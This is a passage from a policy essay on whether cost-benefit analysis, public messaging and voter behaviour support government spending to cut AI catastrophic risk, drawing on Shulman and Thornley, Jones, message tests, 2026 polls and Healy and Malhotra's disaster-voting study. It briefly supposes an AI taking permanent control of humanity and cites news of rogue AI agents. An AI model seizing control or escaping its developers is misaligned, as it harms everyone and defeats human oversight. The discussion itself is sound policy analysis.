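The value of a statistical life is easier to update. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose figures the department keeps current, gives $14.2 million for 2025. The health department's central value is almost the same, at $14.1 million, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The 7 percent discount rate is also still in use. The Office of Management and Budget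 issued new guidance on cost-benefit analysis in 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

At $14.2 million a life, the package's benefits double to $1.3 trillion, and the AI item breaks even with a risk cut of only 1 in 130,000. The package still fails if the risk is ten times lower, since benefits of $130 billion are well short of $400 billion. Estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred, compared with perhaps three for estimates of the value of a life.

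People disagree just as widely about what money can achieve. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) also considers only people alive today. He starts from a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to eliminate that risk, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones then models how much spending would reduce the risk, and in the baseline case he recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

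That recommendation, from a March 2025 draft, doesn't fit the model's inputs. The spending would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The equations appear to count one year of costs against ten years of results. Even though this favors spending, the model's recommended spending is zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent, and also in a third of 10 million simulated cases.

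The two papers differ widely in how effective they assume spending would be. Jones supposes that a full year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would lower AI risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion would lower the combined risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which makes each of their dollars about 28 times as effective. If Jones is right, the first $10 billion would cut AI risk by about 1 in 800,000 and wouldn't pay for itself. No experiment has measured either number, but Shulman and Thornley are probably closer to the truth about early spending, because so little money has gone to the problem that cheap and useful work remains undone.

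### Why longtermism "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would require a government to accept almost any sacrifice by people now alive for a tiny reduction in risk. Suppose, to use an invented number, that 100 trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves 100 million lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $700 trillion, which is several years of world output.

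Shulman and Thornley describe what this could involve. A government might pay scientists in slightly risky fields large salaries to do something else. It might build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else and train to restart civilization. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, medical care and parks. They call such a program "democratically unacceptable," meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and sustain it, because most citizens would stop supporting the government.

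They also think that adopting only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test would give up little safety. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction are also cheap ways to save lives now, and each new measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

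Refuges are an exception because a bunker that lets a few survivors rebuild civilization does almost nothing for most people alive today, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

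Ord, whose estimates the paper borrows, disagreed with the overshoot argument in an online exchange with Thornley. Ord pointed out that most people believe everyone matters equally regardless of race or place of birth, yet nobody concludes from this that governments must impose vast sacrifices on their own citizens. The same goes for the belief that people matter equally whenever they live. A longtermist can think there are limits to what a government may force people to give up, whoever benefits. Ord also objected that no serious longtermist proposal goes as far as the paper's examples. His own long-run target for spending on existential risk is around 1 percent of world output.

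Thornley replied that the paper's target was the argument that adds up future lives, and agreed that other longtermist arguments don't call for too much spending. But those arguments don't establish when a government should stop spending. An official deciding whether to spend a billion dollars needs to know how much the spending must lower the risk to be worthwhile, and officials can calculate that with cost-benefit analysis.

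Thornley is right that a government needs a point at which to stop spending. At one percent of American output, Ord's target would be about $280 billion a year, seven times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

Ord and Thornley also disagreed about democracy. Ord said that leaders may see a moral reason before the public does and then win people over, as happened with the ending of slavery. Thornley did not object to persuasion, but thought it wrong for a government to impose costs far beyond what its citizens are willing to bear for future people. An official who convinces constituents before spending their money would satisfy both.

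Ord's most practical criticism was that cost-benefit arguments bore or even repel many voters and politicians. Thornley answered that the analysis is for deciding which measures deserve funding, and that advocates can use other reasons to win support for them.

### Guessed probabilities and missing costs

The most serious objection to the present-people argument is that its probabilities are guesses. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarizes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for extinction or similarly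 severe disempowerment was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Shulman and Thornley admit that researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

Ord also raised this problem, saying that analysts usually disapprove of basing a large funding decision on speculative estimates. Thornley agreed that it was a major problem but replied that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Unbiased estimates are hard to get, however, because people who study AI catastrophe professionally often chose the subject when they already found the danger credible, while AI developers have reasons to consider it remote.

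Federal agencies have recently become less willing to put dollar values on uncertain benefits. In January 2026, EPA said it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of certain air pollution rules because the figures suggested more certainty than the evidence supported, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). An agency that finds those benefits too uncertain would hardly accept a guess about AI. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) replies that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty and that leaving benefits out abandons decades of expert guidance. This reply is persuasive because when costs appear in dollars and benefits don't, it is easy to treat the benefits as zero, which is also a guess.

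Break-even figures avoid some of the trouble, because an official doesn't have to settle on a probability of catastrophe, only judge whether a program would plausibly cut the risk by 1 in 65,000. But that reduction is so small that almost anyone will accept it as plausible without much thought. Few people intuitively grasp the difference between 1 in 65,000 and 1 in 6.5 million, and at the second figure the program wastes 99 percent of its money.

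Shulman and Thornley also assume that an American is as likely to die in a global catastrophe as anyone else. This is true if AI kills everyone, but a nuclear war that struck American cities could still kill a larger share of people in countries that import their food, through famine, than in the United States. The cautious version of the calculation fails if an American's risk is less than about 62 percent of the world average. The district figure has the same weakness because it is based on equal risk for a farming district and a big port.

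The calculation can also miscount AI disasters because it includes only deaths. Shulman and Thornley treat all of Ord's 10 percent as mass death, but an AI that took permanent control could destroy humanity's potential while leaving billions of people alive. Constituents would presumably care a great deal about that.

The $10 billion pays for research on AI safety and on the norms and institutions that might govern AI. The figure doesn't include what regulation would cost companies and their customers, so it supports a research budget more directly than it supports the audit rule. Suppose that safety rules cost 0.1 percent of GDP every year for a decade, or about $280 billion in total. To break even, they would have to lower the risk of global catastrophe by about 1 in 2,300. If they also delayed useful AI, they would have to lower the risk by more to make up for the losses to people now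 alive.

### Safety for places that didn't pay

A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of an event that would kill 5 billion people saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4 percent of them American. Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting the non-American lives too, and point out that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in the social cost of carbon, its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions. That precedent is weaker now, because in January 2025 the Department of Transportation ordered its staff to stop using such estimates, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* (2025).

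The United States is big and rich enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives, at least on Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, but most countries are too small or too poor for that. Ord pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people and that its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so it would get roughly one twenty-fifth of the benefit for the same money. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share costs. A $1 trillion program that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. Ord agreed that sharing costs would help but noted that international agreements are hard to reach, even when everyone would gain.

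The same problem arises inside the country. If one House district paid for the $10 billion AI program alone, each resident would owe about $13,000 and, at the break-even cut in risk, receive about $30 worth of safety. A state does better because it contains more of the people who benefit. If California's roughly 39 million residents paid the whole bill, the program would break even for them with a cut of about 1 in 7,700. These figures favor national funding, but they are not a reason to stop a state from spending more of its own money.

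Federal taxes can spread the cost of AI safety across every district, but particular members of Congress still have to do the work of passing a law. Shulman and Thornley observe that a safer world is in many people's self-interest, while "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest." A House member who leaves AI safety to colleagues gets the same protection for the district if they succeed. The member can't rely on colleagues as much in a dispute over who pays for a local substation, because the colleagues' constituents have nothing to gain from it.

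## The case for reaching safety policy through everyday concerns

A legislator who thinks preventing catastrophes is worth the money still has to pass a bill. Some advocates of AI safety think the best way to do that is to start with what voters already worry about, especially jobs and children. In their view, public anger over these issues would push Congress to regulate AI, and the resulting laws would include measures, such as independent audits, that also make a catastrophe less likely. Such a policy would win support under the visible-effects test, and much of its benefit would count under the interests test.

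Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out this strategy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The team believes the danger of extinction is real but disagrees with other safety advocates about tactics. It thinks three years of prominent warnings about extinction have failed to produce a mass movement.

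### A contest among 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used this method, called maximum difference scaling, because it forces people to choose between messages, whereas many would give almost everything top marks on an ordinary five-point scale.

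Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the phrasing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to reject the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it ranked only fourth.

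These rankings don't measure how many people each message would persuade. Respondents had to choose a least compelling message even if they found all four on the screen alarming. The message about extinction could lose nearly every comparison and still persuade many people to write to Congress, while the winning message about jobs might persuade hardly anyone.

The test also provides no evidence about how people would vote. Respondents didn't have to sign or write anything, they saw no opposing ads, and every message was about AI. A message about AI and jobs that beats one about AI and extinction could still lose badly to one about rent. Seismic's focus groups gave a more specific reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

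In a larger British trial, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, but jobs did less well than in the smaller study. On an index that set environmental harm at 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. Both studies suggest that extinction is a poor opening message, but they differ on which harm to lead with instead.

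I would be easy to overlook the middling score for weapons of mass destruction.

 

An AI-assisted biological attack is also a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act covers it. Messages about AI-assisted bioweapons did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, though security fears in the news that month may have helped. The test is therefore evidence against leading with extinction, but it doesn't show that voters won't listen to talk of catastrophe.

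Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fare poorly. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so can't picture how fast AI might improve, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that no direct experiment supports these explanations in the case of AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy. They explain its influence by noting that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That's plausible, but it suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than fear of death. If so, warnings about extinction should work better as people see more AI systems misbehave.

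### From a chatbot to an audit law

The strategy reduces catastrophic risk only if a law passed in response to one harm also guards against others. Trippenbach and colleagues' main example is suicide among teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Google searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025, when news broke of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Earlier statements and summits about AI safety had little effect on these searches.

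A legislature responding to such deaths might order only age checks, but it might also require safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmentalism, which joined separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy into one lasting agenda.

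Some of these measures would carry over better than others. A legal right to inspect a model before release is useful whatever the inspector is looking for. The inspections themselves would carry over less well, because a team that can tell whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may know nothing about viruses. A law written for one group of companies could also miss the other, since a child-safety law would aim at companion apps, which can run on small, cheap models, while the FRONTIER Act applies only to frontier models.

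Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a partial precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material on social media, gave the campaign for it much of its force, yet the act also imposes duties concerning terrorism and fraud. But those are still harms that people meet online, and engineered pandemics are much further removed from everyday experience. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that parental controls or content warnings might satisfy the public, and that campaigners would have to keep pressing for general powers after the first win.

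Another reason for the strategy, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, is that the AI industry will always have more money and influence than people who worry about extinction, so they need allies with power of their own. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The article's example of potential allies is an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about AI at the office, nobody knows what a teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and a data center is being built behind the school. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network, whose main worry is extinction, wants safety advocates to "run full speed ahead" toward people like these.

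### The case for keeping quiet

The policy commentator Anton Leicht thinks this approach is likely to produce the wrong laws. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once some aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, a policy's fate depends more on the public mood than on its merits. Suppose that high interest rates push up unemployment and voters blame AI. Congress might respond by taxing AI use, which would do nothing about engineered viruses. If unemployment then fell, interest in regulating AI could fall with it, even though the models would be as dangerous as before.

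Leicht grants that public pressure is effective at blocking policies. The fights over a federal moratorium on state AI laws brought artists in Nashville together with people who feared extinction, and they only needed to share a dislike of the moratorium. But the same allies disagree about what a safety law should contain, and they would have to settle that to write one.

Leicht believes a clumsy law on frontier AI could be worse than none. Heavy-handed rules might lead companies to use their strongest models only inside their own labs, where the public would have less influence over them. Leicht therefore wants companies, experts and legislators to settle safety rules before the subject becomes prominent. Leicht thinks jobs need different treatment, because large-scale redistribution will never pass without public pressure, and advises preparing good proposals in advance.

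According to Transformer, Leicht also worries that a movement about everybody's concerns will end up dropping the issue of extinction. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate one way or another, and that the groups that have organized will shape the result.

Keeping a subject quiet also leaves constituents out of the debate. Leicht takes this objection seriously and answers that representatives are entitled to work out a solution during their term, after which voters can judge the record. This trustee view of representation is respectable, but it suits catastrophe policy badly because much of the record would consist of disasters that didn't happen. Voters who had heard little about the subject would find that record especially hard to judge.

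The advice also depends on companies being willing to compromise. Leicht concedes that if they resist all regulation, advocates have a rational motive for going to the public. An AI fund spent millions against the New York legislator Alex Bores, which suggests that at least part of the industry is unwilling to compromise. And candidates don't fully control what voters bring up, as Perriello found in Virginia.

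### Talking about extinction directly

An official who fears extinction could say so, and that would be more candid. A senator who wants audits because of engineered viruses but talks only about children wins support for reasons other than the real ones, even if everything said about children is true. Voters may feel misled when they find out, and they can't give informed approval to a policy if nobody has told them its main purpose.

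Warnings about extinction don't seem to reduce other worries about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading such warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

Volunteers who canvassed for Bores in Manhattan in 2026 reported that voters were surprisingly open to talking about losing control of AI. One of them, who had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns, said that roughly nine in ten voters stayed for the full conversation. This is weak evidence because the canvassers wanted the subject to go over well, the district is highly educated, and Bores lost. "Losing control" is also ambiguous, since a safety advocate may mean an AI that escapes its developers, while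 a voter may mean companies and employers using AI in ways nobody asked for.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

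In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The similar support for control and protecting workers is a problem for the everyday-concerns strategy, which assumes that voters have to be led to care about control through their concern about jobs. But some respondents may have understood "human control" in an everyday sense, as a person having the final say over a loan or a job application.

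Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fifty-two percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents, which fits the respectable score for weapons in the message test. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9 percent opposed it. Because that question resembles the audit rule and mentions a drawback, it is a better guide to what people would accept than a question about worry alone.

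Support for a slowdown depends heavily on what else the question mentions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent said US companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When a Politico poll that month mentioned foreign competition, respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. An official who cites the 77 percent in Quinnipiac's poll as a mandate for a slowdown should expect to lose much of that support once an opponent mentions China.

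Demand for regulation in general is steadier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59 percent favored strict regulation and 25 percent minimal regulation. The share who were angry about AI had risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Much of the pessimism is about jobs. Nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

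Poll results vary much more on how many people fear a catastrophe, mainly because their questions differ. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the survey with the most demanding wording, which polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
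| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Politico, in Goddard, September 2026 | There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The same person could say no to the first question and yes to the last. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median answer from AI researchers in 2023, would call it unlikely but a real possibility and have good reason to be concerned.

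### Did fear of losing control fall?

Advocates of reaching safety policy through everyday concerns sometimes say, citing Seismic, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who used Seismic's survey, wrote in November 2025 that concern about such scenarios was holding steady at around 60 percent in various polls.

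Differences in question wording probably explain much of the conflict. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the 67 percent presumably comes from an earlier survey that used a different question, and comparing answers to different questions can show a fall even if nobody has changed their mind. Some people also take a question about "control" to be about their employer, while others think of runaway machines.

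The surveys also differ in date and place. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, more than a year before Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Quinnipiac polled only Americans and published its results on September 30, 2026, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents. Concern could have been fairly low in mid-2025 and high in September 2026, and it could fall again when news coverage dies down.

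### Low on the list

All these figures measure concern, but far fewer voters treat AI as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

If 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, then only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6 percent among all voters. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether people treated AI as a leading issue. Some may have been thinking of a distant century, and others may have used the question to express a general dislike of AI.

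Other polls also rank AI low among voters' concerns. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization that Bores had launched. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. This result is easier to believe because Bores's group had reason to hope for a higher ranking. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous twelve months.

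Issue rankings can understate everyday concerns about AI. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including the driver's own. Someone with that worry might well choose "jobs" or "the economy" from a list of issues. A voter who fears extinction has no such familiar heading to choose, so a low ranking for AI is stronger evidence of low concern about extinction than of low concern about work.

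Voters may also see no way to act on the issue at the polls. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Even a voter who ranks AI first can't vote on it if both candidates seem to hold the same position on it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies' building superintelligent AI, but this only slightly supports the title's prediction, because people oppose many things that never affect their vote.

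The Argument's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives. Voters in its poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compares the issue to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. AI could become important to voters just as suddenly. But officials who wait for that may act only after the kind of event that safety policy is supposed to prevent.

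### Why politicians leave automation alone

It is odd that politicians haven't competed to offer action if so many people want it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Berlin research institute RFBerlin, reports an experiment designed to find out why. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. Yet party platforms in Europe and the United States gave the subject little space.

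The other respondents each read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do some of both. Respondents could then choose one of three matching petitions on the website Change.org, or none.

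The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign any petition by 3 percentage points, and the balanced one by 3.5. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize, which would give politicians a reason to avoid the issue.

That conclusion is too broad. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and resembles the everyday-concerns strategy, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on signing. The lack of effect on signing is still discouraging for a strategy that needs active voters. It is also discouraging that only about 3 percent of the sample went on to sign a petition on the website, and that the statements' effects on policy preferences had vanished when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later.

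The experiment also lends some support to Leicht. The pessimistic statement raised support for regulation and redistribution only slightly, about as much as the optimistic one did. The pessimistic statement stood out in raising support for taxing robots, which would not make a frontier model safer.

Battiston and colleagues inferred the politicians' reasoning from voters' responses. Respondents read statements about the economy, not catastrophe, almost two years before the September 2026 polls. The study shows that a politician in 2024 had little to gain from raising the issue of automation, which is probably less true now.

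### Indifferent, or voting on other things?

Polls suggest that constituents care about catastrophic risk but seldom vote on it. Respondents supported safety standards by 86 percent to 9 percent in a question that mentioned slower development, which they would have no reason to do if they didn't care. But their concern weakens when a pollster mentions falling behind other countries, and it barely affects how they rank AI against other issues. Exit polls and ballot measures are a better guide to how people vote.

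Most constituents have told pollsters that they want independent safety standards for AI. A delegate who looked only at issue rankings would wrongly conclude that they want nothing done, because the rankings measure what might decide a vote. An official who supports such standards is doing what constituents ask, but can't count on them to notice.

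## Whether voters reward disasters that are prevented

Voters who want protection from catastrophe still have to work out which officials provided it. Retrospective voters judge officials by results, but they can learn almost nothing from results when a disaster is rare.

### Ninety-eight terms out of a hundred

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and an official passes a law that halves it. That would be a great achievement, since Shulman and Thornley expect their whole $400 billion package to remove only about one-eighteenth of the risk. The chance of a catastrophe during a four-year term falls from

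1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% to 1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 2.0%.

In about 96 terms out of 100, no catastrophe would happen even without the law. In another two, a catastrophe happens despite the law. So in about 98 terms out of 100, voters see the same outcome whether or not the official acts.

Even a perfectly rational voter can't get much out of this. Take one who starts by thinking the law is as likely to halve the risk as to do nothing. After a term without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts the chance that the law works at

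0.980 ÷ (0.980 + 0.961) ≈ 50.5%.

After ten terms without a disaster, the voter is 55 percent confident. The voter would need about 146 such terms, or some 580 years, to become 95 percent confident.

A catastrophe gives the voter more evidence, but still not much. The voter should then put the chance that the law works at about one in three. If half of all officials passed laws that halved the risk, and voters removed everyone who was in office during a catastrophe, about a third of those removed would have passed such a law. A risk of 1 percent a year is also high. Toby Ord's estimate for AI comes to about 1 percent a decade, and at that rate the law would change the outcome in only 2 terms out of 1,000.

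Voters can still read the law or listen to people who have. But then they are judging the policy by arguments rather than results, and they lose the advantage of retrospective voting, which is that they don't have to understand the policy.

### What voters did in 3,141 counties

Floods and storms strike often enough for researchers to check how voters respond to spending on prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending to votes in 3,141 American counties and similar units for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes. Then they estimated how the vote share of the president's party in each county depended on both:

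vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁(damage) + β₂(relief) + β₃(preparedness) + β₄(previous vote share) + error.

The county effect accounts for whatever stays constant about a place, such as being on a hurricane coast, and the year effect accounts for whatever hit the whole country in that election, such as a recession. The remaining comparison is mostly between each county and itself. It shows whether the president's party did better there than usual, allowing for the national result, when the county had received more money than usual.

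Raising a county's relief spending from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even at the top of the estimate's 95 percent confidence range, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained only about 0.12 points.

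Preparedness was nevertheless the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles lowered disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and the extra spending would have cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved

(0.01 × 0.105 × $47 billion) ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37.

A levee keeps protecting people after that. The later savings add up to about $15 for each dollar spent, assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual wear. Relief had no significant effect on later damage.

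The 0.105 figure is much less certain than the voting result. Its margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13 in savings in the first cycle, though even the low end is a profit. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would presumably do less good.

Federal spending favored relief, which voters reward, over preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, and most of that 5 cents went to firefighting grants meant chiefly for terrorism. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one more dollar of preparedness per person, about $291 million in all, would have been worth roughly $4 billion to the public. They roughly estimate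 that presidents would have spent it if preparedness had brought at least an eighth of the political reward of relief.

The estimate for relief is the weakest part of the study because presidents don't hand out relief at random. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more of it. The model controls for each county's previous vote, but it can't control for everything a White House knows about where its support is growing. The study found no such favoritism in preparedness spending, so this problem barely affects the finding on preparedness, which matters most here.

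The study also covers only presidential votes. In a preliminary analysis of Senate races, Healy and Malhotra again found an effect of preparedness close to zero, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Voters might reward a House member who campaigns on a particular levee more than a president whose agencies paid for hundreds of them.

### Five reasons voters might not care

Healy and Malhotra suggest five reasons why voters might reward relief and ignore preparedness. Their data supported only one of them, and only partly.

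One explanation is the difference between private and public goods. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular farmer or household, while a levee protects everybody behind it. When the researchers separated relief payments to individuals from collective spending such as clearing debris, they found that only the payments won votes. They couldn't usefully test this for preparedness, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

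This reason applies fully to AI safety rules, since audits don't give voters money. It also suggests that publicity alone may not solve the problem, because residents can see crews clearing wreckage from their street, and they apparently didn't reward the president for it.

Voters may also not know about preparedness. Television crews are more likely to film rescues than culverts. Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects, which should be easier to notice, earned no more votes than small ones, but they had no measure of news coverage and so couldn't rule out that voters were unaware of the projects. AI rules could be harder to notice than flood control, because there is nothing to photograph at an audit, or easier, because the passage of a national AI law would get far more coverage than a county's flood grant.

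The most serious problem for AI is that voters can't see what would have happened without prevention, and Healy and Malhotra report no test of this. People can't see the damage a levee prevented, but after a storm they can at least see how high the water rose against it, while a successful AI audit leaves no comparable evidence of the danger.

Credit can also go to the wrong person. A levee finished in 1996 may not face its first big storm until someone else is president. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term and found that voters ignored those as well. This is a weak test, because the first big storm may come ten years after a project is finished, even if it was finished within the term. With AI, nobody may get the credit, because a catastrophe that never happens, unlike a storm that a levee holds back, gives no later official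 an occasion to claim success.

The fifth reason is shortsightedness. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years, and Healy and Malhotra took this as evidence that voters aren't especially shortsighted about disasters. The result suggests that voters remember relief for a few years, but it doesn't show that they give enough weight to the future. A voter who doesn't care about floods ten years from now would ignore preparedness whenever the government paid for it. Shortsightedness should matter less for AI if the danger is only a few years away, as some experts believe.

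### Voters who say they want prevention

In surveys, voters express considerable support for disaster prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent said the government should prioritize prevention, while 20 percent chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. When asked about disaster spending before the survey had mentioned prevention, 30 percent brought it up in their own words, nearly as many as brought up relief.

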